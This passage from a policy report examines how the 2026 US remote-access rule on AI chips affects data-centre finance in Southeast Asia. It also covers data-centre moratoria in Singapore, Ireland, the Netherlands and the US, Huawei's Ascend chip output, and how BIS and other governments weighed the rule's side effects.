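| Main sources of money | Bank loans | Hyperscalers' cash flow, bonds and private credit |
| Who owns the large rental sites | US private equity firms, regional conglomerates and China-linked companies | Specialist data centre operators and neoclouds |

The first two rows are from Garcia Herrero, who also gives figures on lenders. Southeast Asian data centres have raised $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023. Banks from the region provided 31% of this (about $15 billion), European banks 19% (about $9 billion) and Chinese banks 12% (about $6 billion).

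By comparison, hyperscalers worldwide were due to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Losses on loans in Southeast Asia could be serious for a bank in Kuala Lumpur but small for the investors who finance most of the world's AI data centres.

Garcia Herrero counts only $3.6 billion of Chinese and Southeast Asian bank loans to projects that earn more than 80% of their revenue from China-linked customers, and warns that this is an underestimate because data are scarce. Between 32% and 63% of the region's running capacity has links to China. If loans are proportional to capacity, the same shares of $48 billion give a rough upper estimate of $15–30 billion.

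ByteDance reportedly wanted a syndicated loan of about $30 billion for data centres in Southeast Asia, and fifteen Chinese banks promised $18.9 billion (64%) of it. If ByteDance could no longer use the data centres, it would still have to repay the loan from its other income, so the banks would probably lose much less than the lenders to a neocloud that depended on ByteDance as a tenant.

Private equity firms could lose money sooner than banks. US firms own four of the region's ten largest operators and are considering selling all four. Buyers will now offer less for sites that might lose their main tenant. That would be a loss for the sellers and their investors, but the data centres could keep running under a new owner.

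### Whether the losses would spread or stay local

The compute that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia is small compared with the world market. The earlier estimate of about 690,000 H100 equivalents is roughly 3.5% of the 20 million that chipmakers sold from 2022 to 2025. At the price per H100 equivalent of ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster, the hardware would cost about $19 billion. If its owners borrowed 70% of that, they would owe lenders about $13 billion.

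CoreWeave alone owes almost four times as much. Even if lenders lost half of the $13 billion, the loss would be about a tenth of what Nvidia earned in one quarter. BNN Bloomberg reports that US technology giants were expected to spend more than $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, so $19 billion is about ten days of that spending.

That spending could limit the damage. A hyperscaler that has waited years for a grid connection might gladly take over a finished data hall in Johor, and US companies are exempt from the five-country licence. This would help lenders who financed the building more than lenders who financed the chips, because Google and Amazon may want to use the power and space for their own chips instead of the Nvidia servers already installed there.

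The case for wider trouble depends more on how investors react to the first loss than on its size. Chip companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index lost more than $1.6 trillion in value during October's sell-off, although CoreWeave had not missed a payment. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published ten days after BIS announced its rule, warned that AI financing was becoming more complex, circular and opaque. According to now財經's summary of the report, *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to another. Lenders that can't tell which borrowers depend on Chinese tenants may charge every borrower more.

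Hyperscalers also have less spare money than their size suggests. The Bank of England estimated their potential exposure, including debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, at slightly more than $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). Hyperscalers could easily absorb a few gigawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia, but probably not a general fall in demand for AI, because they would then be trying to leave data centres themselves.

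A loss in Johor would most directly affect a provider in Texas by lowering rents. If all the Chinese-rented capacity in Southeast Asia came onto the market, rents would fall by about 8% in the simple model used earlier. For the provider with 10,000 chips, an 8% fall on every contract would lower its cover from 2.1 to 1.9. Most of its contracts would not come up for renewal right away, so the first-year effect would be smaller.

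Cover drops below 1 only if all its rents fall by more than about 37%, from $3.50 to below $2.19 an hour. Rents for some multi-year contracts reportedly fell by close to that much in November, by 30–40%. The rule is too small to explain that drop on its own. If rents stayed that low and the drop spread to most chips, many neoclouds would struggle to repay their loans, whether or not they had Chinese tenants.

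A chain of defaults caused by the rule alone is therefore unlikely. It would require the displaced chips to stay idle for most of a year, or lenders to treat the losses as a warning about AI companies everywhere. The second is harder to rule out after an autumn in which investors sold AI debt for several unrelated reasons. Neoclouds that need to replace short-term loans in 2027 would be the first outside Asia to suffer, because they can't wait for investors' confidence to return.

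## Whether restricted compute disappears, moves or is replaced

When a government limits compute in one place, companies may give up the capacity, build it somewhere else, or buy from another supplier. Limits on building data centres have mostly moved them to nearby towns or countries. Limits on Nvidia's chips are harder to get around, because Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A Chinese developer that loses access to a cluster in Malaysia will therefore struggle to replace it, even if another customer is soon using the same chips.

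### Singapore's pause on new data centres

In 2019 Singapore's government told the industry to pause new data centres. Its economic development agency, EDB, later explained that data centres use a lot of land, water and energy and add to the country's carbon emissions. They were using 7% of Singapore's electricity, according to Fortune (2025). DatacenterDynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk, and GDS for 80MW data center trial* reports that operators could still build sites the government had already authorised. The Edge Singapore puts the resulting capacity limit at 1.4 gigawatts.

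Singapore gradually began to reopen to new data centres in 2022. In 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators, according to EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre-call*. Mingtiandi's *Singapore picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in data centre pilot programme* reports that more than 20 bidders had applied and that the winners included the Chinese operator GDS and a joint venture between AirTrunk and ByteDance. The next award came in August 2026, when the government provisionally gave four operators 200 megawatts in total, on conditions listed in EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026). The government will consider a third round in 18 to 24 months, according to W.Media's *Singapore’s DC-CFA2 winners announced; third CFA possible* (2026).

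The two awards add up to 280 megawatts in seven years, a fifth of the 1.4 gigawatts. But Singapore kept its existing industry. In 2022 the property firm Cushman & Wakefield still ranked it joint second with Silicon Valley among the world's data centre markets, according to DatacenterDynamics' *After the moratorium*.

Much of the growth went across the strait to Johor. *Can the data centre goldrush go green*, from the Australian law firm Mallesons, describes capacity there rising from a reported 10 megawatts to between 1,600 and 2,000 in four years. This overstates the growth, because the first figure counts only running data centres and the second includes planned ones. A better measure is the 897 megawatts of installed capacity that the ratings agency Moody's counted in May 2026, according to EdgeProp's *Johor a cost-efficient data centre alternative to Singapore* (2026).

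### How much of Johor's growth the pause explains

Johor also attracted data centres with its land, power supply, investment incentives and closeness to Singapore, according to Moody's. Building a data centre in Singapore cost $14.53 per watt in 2025, more than anywhere except Tokyo, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026). At that price, a 100-megawatt site costs about $1.45 billion, excluding chips.

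But Johor had plenty of land before 2019 too, and hardly anyone built data centres there. Land can explain why operators chose Johor once they could not expand in Singapore, but not why they came when they did. The timing fits the pause better. DC Byte (2024), a market research firm, found in February 2024 that most of Johor's first 1,500 megawatts, including planned sites, had appeared within three years. That puts the start of the boom in about 2021, by which time operators could have found land and partners. Batam, an Indonesian island close to Singapore, also grew quickly after the pause.

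Power prices seem to have mattered less. Electricity for large data centres in Johor became 10–15% more expensive in July 2025, but running one there was still much cheaper than in Singapore. A director at a credit rating firm, quoted in EdgeProp's *Johor’s proximity to Singapore remains key*, said cost was not the main factor in choosing a site.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how much demand Singapore turned away. Suppose its 1.4 gigawatts would otherwise have grown by 5–10% a year from 2019 to 2026:

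1. Singapore would have added between 0.57 and 1.33 gigawatts.
2. It awarded 0.28 gigawatts, so it turned away between 0.29 and 1.05.
3. Johor had 0.9 gigawatts installed in 2026, so the pause could account for anything from a third of this to all of it.

Singapore's pause can't also explain the capacity planned in Johor. JLL, a property consultancy, counted another 2,570 megawatts of planned capacity there in mid-2025. Running and planned capacity together come to about 3,500 megawatts, and even the higher estimate of Singapore's lost growth is less than a third of that. The AI boom and Chinese demand better explain the rest, since both grew strongly after 2022.

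Chinese demand is also only a partial explanation. American companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle have invested $23.3 billion in Malaysia, according to Mallesons' *Navigating data centre opportunities across APAC*. The effect of Chinese demand also overlaps with that of the pause, because ByteDance and GDS wanted capacity in Singapore and won some when they could. If Singapore had offered more capacity, some of the Chinese companies now in Johor might have rented it instead.

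Singapore paused data-centre development to save land and electricity, not to restrict China. But the pause helped concentrate data centres in a country where more than 45% of running capacity has links to China, and the US rule of November 2026 then restricted the China-linked tenants. Staying in Singapore would not have protected the operators, because both countries are on the five-country licence list. The pause therefore probably affected where the losses fell more than how large they were.

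### Grid limits around Dublin and Amsterdam

In Ireland the limit applied to electricity connections. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid operators to judge each proposed data centre by its location and by whether it could generate its own power or use less during a shortage. The national grid operator, EirGrid, then offered almost no new connections around Dublin and expected this to continue until at least 2028.

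In Ireland, data centres that already had connection contracts kept growing. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. Some developers without a connection planned gas-fired generators on site, and others considered other European cities. In December 2025 the regulator reopened connections to data centres that provide enough generation or storage to match their own demand.

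Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centres in July 2019. They resumed approvals a year later, with designated zones and limits on total power. In 2022 the Dutch government confined the largest new sites to two areas in the north, where Google and Microsoft had already built. Meta abandoned a planned campus at Zeewolde the same year after political opposition. Some demand could therefore move within the Netherlands, while other projects had to go abroad or were lost.

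### Pauses in American counties and in New York

Local governments in the United States have turned to moratoria much more recently. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports that a research group affiliated with the University of Virginia had identified more than 300 in force across 45 states as of early November 2026. The group counted 196 passed between June and August, and only 28 from September. The most common length is one year.

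Fewer than 1% of the almost 39,000 counties, cities and townships in the United States have a moratorium. That share understates how restrictive the moratoriums are, because local governments tend to act where developers want to build. Still, a developer turned away by one county can usually try another.

A statewide pause is harder to get around. On 14 July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted new data centres that need more than 50 megawatts while officials study their effects. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that large projects seeking more than 12 gigawatts in total were waiting for grid connections in the state. That figure overstates the lost supply, because it includes other kinds of project and developers often apply for more sites than they intend to build. Developers could also respond to the threshold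 by proposing several smaller data centres, which could still be large, since 50 megawatts is enough for about 24,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

The next day, *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported that the industry mainly worried that other Democratic states would copy New York. By then, legislators in fourteen states had introduced bills to restrict data centres, and Maine's governor had vetoed a statewide moratorium. New York itself may go further, since a bill with stricter rules was on its way to the governor in early December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

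States are also doing less to attract data centres. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, found that 11% of bills in the 2026 legislatures offered new or larger incentives, compared with 32% in an earlier set covering several years. By contrast, President Trump signed a law on 3 December to speed up federal permits, though Hunter points out that data centres typically don't need them.

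It is too early to see any effect on national capacity or to trace where American projects have gone. A one-year pause may do little harm to a project that already has to wait four to seven years for a grid connection, provided it keeps its place in the queue. Repeated extensions would be more serious, because lenders would not know when to expect rent.

| Place | What the government or grid operator limited | Local capacity afterwards | Where demand went |
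|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, from 2019 | New data centres; competitive awards since the reopening | Authorised sites continued; 280 MW of new awards | Johor and Batam |
| Dublin, from 2021 | Grid connections | Grew under existing contracts | On-site gas generation; other cities |
| Amsterdam, from 2019 | New sites, then total power and zones | Limited growth in designated zones | Partly to the north of the country |
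| New York, from July 2026 | New data centres above 50 MW | Too early to measure | Unknown |
| US counties and cities, mostly 2026 | New data centres, usually for a year | Too early to measure | Probably other counties and states |

### Why a chip quota is harder to escape

A company that could not build in Singapore could install the same Nvidia servers in Johor. But moving, or opening a subsidiary elsewhere, does not help a company whose access to the chips is restricted. Under the country caps of 2025, a Malaysian neocloud that used up its allowance would have met a similar limit in Thailand or Brazil. Under the November rule, a Chinese developer above the threshold needs its provider to hold a licence whether the servers are in Finland or Malaysia.

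A quota on one group of buyers may reduce the world's total compute only a little, because everyone else can still buy Nvidia's chips. But if enough places ban data centre construction at the same time, there will be nowhere to install the chips. Singapore's pause on new data centres did little damage to regional supply because Johor had spare land and power. American developers have fewer such alternatives, since 45 states have local moratoria and in November the new governor of Texas called for a halt to construction.

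A buyer that faces a chip quota can smuggle chips or look for a supplier outside US control. Buying from Nvidia's American competitors doesn't help, because the same export rules cover their chips. The realistic alternative is a Chinese chip, above all Huawei's Ascend series.

### What Huawei can make

Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions. The 950PR has slower memory and suits the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's prompt. The 950DT has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and is better at generating the answer. Epoch AI estimates that the 950DT does about half as much eight-bit arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT at four-bit arithmetic.

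Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei chips. What limits the number is mostly memory:

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Source of the memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from the Chinese maker CXMT |
| Ascend 910C (older model) | 430,000 | Samsung HBM that Huawei stockpiled, and smuggled HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
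| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Huawei's output is equivalent to about 880,000 H100s, which is 3.8% of the 23 million H100 equivalents Nvidia will ship. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the figure at 4%, deliberately assuming a higher output of two million Huawei chips. Both calculations compare theoretical speeds. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so the real difference is probably larger.

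About a third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is almost 200 times as large. By 2028 Nvidia has 11 times as much memory but gets 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is still about 100 times as large.

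Even the estimate for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not said who makes its HBM.

SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* is more optimistic about processor production. It calculates that the Chinese foundry SMIC and its partners could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year if they used all their advanced production lines for them. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, because the dies need suitable memory to become finished AI chips. The calculation suggests that Huawei's output could rise quickly if China solved its memory problem.

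Huawei also tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. It planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips in late 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Epoch AI thinks these systems could narrow the gap for some kinds of inference, but Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well chips far apart in the system communicate. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months but admits that supply cannot keep up with demand.

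### Chinese companies have switched at home, mostly for inference

AI chip sales in China are shifting from Nvidia to Huawei. The broker Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, and Huawei's to reach about half, according to Park's *The Great Decoupling*. Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*).

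US rules caused much of Chinese companies' shift away from Nvidia, since they bar it from selling its Blackwell chips in China. Beijing's campaign for self-sufficiency also encouraged the shift, and sales figures don't show how much each contributed. The figures also overstate the shift because they leave out smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's central estimate of that rented compute is about 1.03 million H100 equivalents, more than the total compute of the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

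Chinese companies have switched to domestic chips much less for training. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that leading developers such as DeepSeek still train largely on Nvidia's chips. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

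Prices help explain the division. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, which matters most for training. But the two chips move data to and from memory at the same speed per dollar, which often matters more when a model is generating answers.

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of the chip's 2026 output. These 160,000 chips would have roughly the same theoretical computing power as the 36,000 Nvidia B200s that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia.

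Huawei therefore has little to offer Chinese companies that lose access to data centres abroad. Replacing the 690,000 H100 equivalents that they rent in Southeast Asia would take more than three-quarters of its 2026 output, and customers already want more than it can make. Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing a shortage of components, and in the short run more demand would mostly raise its prices again. Buyers in Shenzhen's grey market pay about six times the usual price for Nvidia chips, which they would not do if Huawei's were a good and available substitute.

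In the longer run, the extra demand could help Huawei. Nvidia improved its software partly by working with leading AI developers that found faults in it. Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers could do the same for Huawei as restrictions push more of their work onto its chips, but considers this process to be at an early stage. Higher profits could also pay for new factories. For the United States, these would be drawbacks of restricting rentals, but they depend on Chinese companies making enough memory and chips to take advantage of the demand.

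### Few third countries have bought Chinese chips

Malaysia could become the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's Ascend 910C for a national AI project, but it had signed nothing by early September. The project is worth about $494 million, a fifth of the value of ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster.

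Reports of Malaysia's interest came more than two months before the November rule, so the rule did not cause it. The five-country licence has since made Nvidia's chips harder for Malaysian companies to obtain, which gives them more reason to look for an alternative. But in 2025 the US government warned that using Huawei's 910C anywhere in the world could violate its export rules. Supply could also be limited, because the 910C relies on foreign memory that Epoch AI expects Huawei to run out of.

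Elsewhere, Huawei's exports are mostly still at the planning stage. The company has explored sales in Egypt, according to The Straits Times, and in June it was considering Latin America (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*).

Huawei can also rent its chips to foreign customers over the network. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that it began selling computing on Ascend 950 clusters to customers outside China on 30 November 2026. The launch came eleven days after the US rule took effect, but Huawei had announced the timetable in September. The service's effect on supply will depend on how many chips Huawei sets aside for foreign customers while Chinese customers are waiting.

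### China's draft controls on AI exports

Countries that turn to China for a more dependable supply may face export controls there too. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers, and that the ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable.

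The draft covers Chinese companies that deploy restricted models overseas, but not foreigners who use the models through a website, app or programming interface. This is almost the reverse of the US rule, which restricts remote use. A Chinese developer that wanted to run a restricted model in a Malaysian data centre might need Beijing's permission for the model, and its provider might need a US licence for the chips.

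The effect on Huawei's exports is harder to predict. If the final list covers the technology that connects its large clusters, foreign buyers could face delays or conditions. But Beijing backs a campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad, so it has a reason to approve such exports quickly. ChinaTalk notes that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, which at least gives Beijing more information about these exports.

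### Two supply systems of very different sizes

The supply of AI compute has already partly split. China has its own chip designers, foundries, memory makers and clouds, and Chinese companies use them for a growing share of inference. These companies are unlikely to abandon them if US policy changes, because it has changed suddenly several times before and their government wants them to buy from Chinese suppliers.

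A second system large enough to supply the rest of the world is much further away. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Chinese memory factories expand so quickly that Huawei makes the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030, which is still only 12–18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. The estimate could be too low if Chinese engineers learn to do without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but for the next few years most countries outside China will depend on chips that fall under US rules.

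For these countries, Chinese chips provide little protection against a shortage or a new restriction. If a neocloud in Jakarta can't get 5,000 GB300s, it would need almost 40,000 of the 950DT to match their rated performance, or about an eighth of that chip's output for 2026. Chinese companies, by contrast, can do more inference at home and keep some training abroad below the US threshold, but they would have to delay or shrink much of the training they had rented Nvidia's chips for.

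## How governments have weighed the side effects

Between January 2025 and November 2026, the US government adopted a worldwide rule on AI chips, abandoned it and introduced a narrower one. Officials justified both rules mainly on security grounds, and the reversal mainly by citing harm to business and diplomacy. They rarely quantified the security benefits or the harm. Governments in Southeast Asia had to react to US decisions, and Malaysia told its data centres to comply.

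### The AI Diffusion Rule and small orders

A worldwide licence requirement affects a lot of harmless trade, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed parts of the AI Diffusion Rule to reduce that effect. In its summary of the rule, BIS (2025) described the licence exceptions and advance approvals as ways to ease exports to users in countries that raised no security or foreign policy concerns. The White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders would be too small to need a licence, and mentioned universities and medical institutions as typical buyers.

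The White House estimated the rule's side effects by counting orders instead of chips. If 99 universities each ordered 100 chips and one cloud provider ordered 13,000, the small-order exception would cover 99% of the orders but only 43% of the chips. Critics of the rule were mostly worried about large clusters, which the estimate did not address.

BIS also allowed time to find problems with the rule. Companies had 120 days before most of it applied, and 365 days for some of the security requirements on approved data centres (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that the public could comment until 15 May 2025, the day most companies would have had to start complying. BIS could therefore have read many of the objections and changed the rule before it affected anyone. But the Biden administration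 published the rule in its last week in office, so the comments went to officials who had not written it.

### Why the government dropped the rule

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that BIS justified this by saying the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with other countries.

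Critics had predicted these side effects in January, and BIS now accepted them without estimating their size. It also did not estimate the security risk of dropping the caps, such as how much more compute Chinese companies might obtain through third countries.

The announcement came two days before the comment period closed. Morrison Foerster writes that it came amid protests from industry and from US partners and allies, so lobbying and diplomacy probably mattered more than the comments. Lobbying and diplomacy favour large companies and friendly governments. A small neocloud in Jakarta is more likely to be heard through public comments, if officials read them before they decide.

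The reversal also left companies unsure which parts of the old rule still applied. BIS promised a replacement, but it did not formally remove the old rule from the regulations until eighteen months later.

### Protecting American buyers and chips already in use

BIS considered the chip shortage most directly in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on sales to China. The rule in the Federal Register limits those sales to half the US volume. Exporters must also show that the sales will not delay orders for use in the United States, allowing for normal delivery times, or divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.

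These conditions treat supply as limited and put American buyers first. Buyers in Europe or Japan get no such protection. The same reasoning would support restricting Chinese rentals, but BIS did not mention any benefit to other customers when it announced the remote-access rule ten months later.

In 2026, officials also drafted a rule that would have tied large foreign chip orders to investment in the United States. Such a condition would force a foreign cloud provider to borrow more. If it had to invest one dollar in the United States for every two it spent on chips, a $1 billion order would require another $500 million. The provider would own what it invested in, but the extra construction would be in a country where grid connections already take years. BIS's summary of the November rule contains no such condition.

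In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made its clearest effort to avoid leaving chips unusable. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies still applied, so some data centres might have received chips without a required licence. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), BIS let those data centres keep using and servicing the chips "until further notice".

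That prevented a sudden loss of capacity but did little to reassure lenders, because BIS could withdraw the permission at any time. The permission also shows that BIS was willing to treat chips in use more leniently than new shipments. The November rule is stricter, since existing services above the threshold must stop after 90 days if they have no licence.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has considered several bills that would make controls stricter or give American buyers priority.

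| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS control remote use of chips | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| Chip Security Act | Require location checks on exported AI chips | Passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in March 2026 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China | In negotiations over the annual defence bill in November 2026 |
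| GAIN AI Act | Give US buyers priority over buyers in China and other restricted countries | Passed the Senate as part of its defence bill in October 2025; left out of the final law |

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026). The margin shows that members of both parties want to restrict Chinese access to rented chips, but not how much disruption they would accept. BIS has since restricted rentals without the bill by controlling what the chips are used for instead of the rental service itself. The bill would still give BIS clearer legal authority and could cover data centres inside the United States.

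The GAIN AI Act dealt most directly with supply. Its supporters wanted to stop chipmakers from selling to China while American customers were waiting. The bill failed, but BIS included a similar idea in its January 2026 conditions.

The AI OVERWATCH Act could add to uncertainty even if Congress never blocked a sale, because buyers and suppliers would have to wait for both BIS and Congress to decide. EconoTimes reported on 19 November that the bill had reached the defence negotiations.

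### How officials made the remote-access rule

BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the November rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

Who wrote the rule matters because BIS has to process the licences, and its staff know how long applications take and how many more they could handle. It isn't public whether they influenced the 90-day deadline. The Treasury oversees parts of the financial system and led trade talks with China in 2025, so its officials were well placed to consider loans to data centres and the risk of Chinese retaliation, but the rule's summary mentions neither. Companies must now send BIS their comments on choices that, by the bureau's own account, other departments made.

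The scandal over Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips, added political pressure. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Morrison Foerster notes that people were then predicting intense congressional oversight. Two days after the announcement, the House Energy and Commerce Committee confirmed in a letter that it was looking into the allegations about Huang.

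The scandal probably explains when the rule was announced better than it explains what the rule says. News outlets had reported in August, more than two months before Huang resigned, that Washington was considering limits on remote access. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported before the announcement that the rule could help the department answer its critics. A department under criticism has a reason to publish quickly and less reason to spend weeks estimating what a rule would cost Malaysian landlords.

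The government issued the rule as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public comments on it. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip the usual notice and comment. The same law prevents most court challenges to how BIS makes its rules. Because no advance notice was required, BIS also did not have to analyse the rule's effect on small American businesses, as US agencies often must.

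Like the 2026 rule, the AI Diffusion Rule was an interim final rule, but companies had four months to comment before they had to comply. The 2026 rule applied from the day its comment period began. Comments close on 19 January 2027, which leaves BIS 29 days to read them and make changes before existing services need a licence on 17 February.

### What BIS explained and what it left out

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave detailed reasons for worrying about Chinese access to compute. It wrote that advanced models could help to develop conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, and could support disinformation, cyber-espionage and the theft of algorithms. BIS's summary does not estimate how much the rule would reduce these dangers, how many data centres it would affect or what it would cost them.

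The evidence about the five countries is also thin. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS did not publish its evidence for each country, or explain how much of the problem it could have solved by enforcing existing rules better. BIS describes the risk of diversion in these countries as "higher-than-normal" in one place and "unacceptable" in another, which are different standards. A higher-than-normal risk can still be worth accepting if the trade is valuable enough, so calling it unacceptable requires some judgement about the trade's value.

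Some of the evidence may be secret, and intelligence about smuggling routes could reveal sources if BIS published it. That risk is a good reason to withhold details about particular companies, a weaker reason to withhold the number of suspected cases in each country, and no reason to withhold an estimate of how many ordinary shipments would need a licence.

Several provisions of the November rule reduce its side effects:

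| Provision | Harm it limits | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption for recommender systems | Loss of Chinese retail and social media customers | Suppliers still need licences to ship chips for this work to the five countries |
| Threshold of 12 million TPP | Loss of small Chinese customers; a flood of applications | Some sellers refuse to supply providers with any Chinese customers |
| 90 days for existing services | Sudden loss of paying tenants | Tenants must leave or shrink if a licence comes late |
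| 30 days for shipments under way | Chips stuck in transit | Servers that had not yet left the factory need a licence |
| Exclusion of US companies from the five-country licence | Delays to American projects; empty data centres that US companies could take over | Local competitors still have to wait |

BIS justified both the threshold and the exemption for recommender systems by the level of threat, not as economic relief. It could therefore remove either if its view of the threat changed, whatever the cost to data centres.

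The exclusion of US companies is harder to explain by security alone, and probably also reflects a wish to spare American business. US agencies can supervise American companies more easily, and exporters must report what they ship to these companies. But American ownership does not rule out diversion, as the 2026 indictment of three men linked to the US server maker Super Micro suggests. The exclusion also leaves much of the burden on foreign companies.

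### Malaysia's and Singapore's responses

Malaysia's government said on 18 November that data centres there had to comply with the US rules. The country has a large industry to protect, with nearly $100 billion invested since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). The Business Times reported that only 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects were operating in November, so more than half may still need chips. BIS had threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Defying Washington would put the projects not yet operating at risk to keep Chinese tenants, some of whom may be able to stay anyway.

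Malaysia introduced export controls on American AI chips in 2025, under pressure from Washington. On 12 November 2026, four days before BIS announced its rule, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres. Companies would have to disclose the operator and location of each planned site and how many GPUs they would import, according to a Reuters report, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

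That information would help officials notice if chips later disappeared from a data centre. It would be much less useful for enforcing the US limit on rentals, because the list does not include tenants. A site could report all its chips correctly while renting them all to a Chinese developer. Johari was mainly concerned that companies might import chips and then re-export them. He saw no law under which to investigate a company that bought GPUs for its own data centres.

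The proposal would burden providers much less than a licence requirement, since no chip would have to stop working. If tenants were added to the list, Malaysia could also tell BIS how much capacity the threshold affects. But doing so might help the United States remove customers from Malaysian data centres, which may be one reason to ask only about chips.

Singapore has worked with the United States on individual cases. In June 2025, US agents and Singaporean officials checked Megaspeed, according to The Business Times. Earlier that year, Singapore had charged three men with fraud, accusing them of misleading server suppliers about where the machines would end up. After the November rule, Garekar reported that the government was studying it.

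Such investigations affect only suspected offenders, but they are slow. Seventeen months passed between the check on Megaspeed and the US decision to blacklist it. The US government may have concluded that it could not rely on individual cases to stop diversion, although BIS has not published evidence of this. A licence requirement for every non-American buyer in Singapore takes effect sooner but also affects many companies that nobody suspects.

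### The blacklisting of Megaspeed

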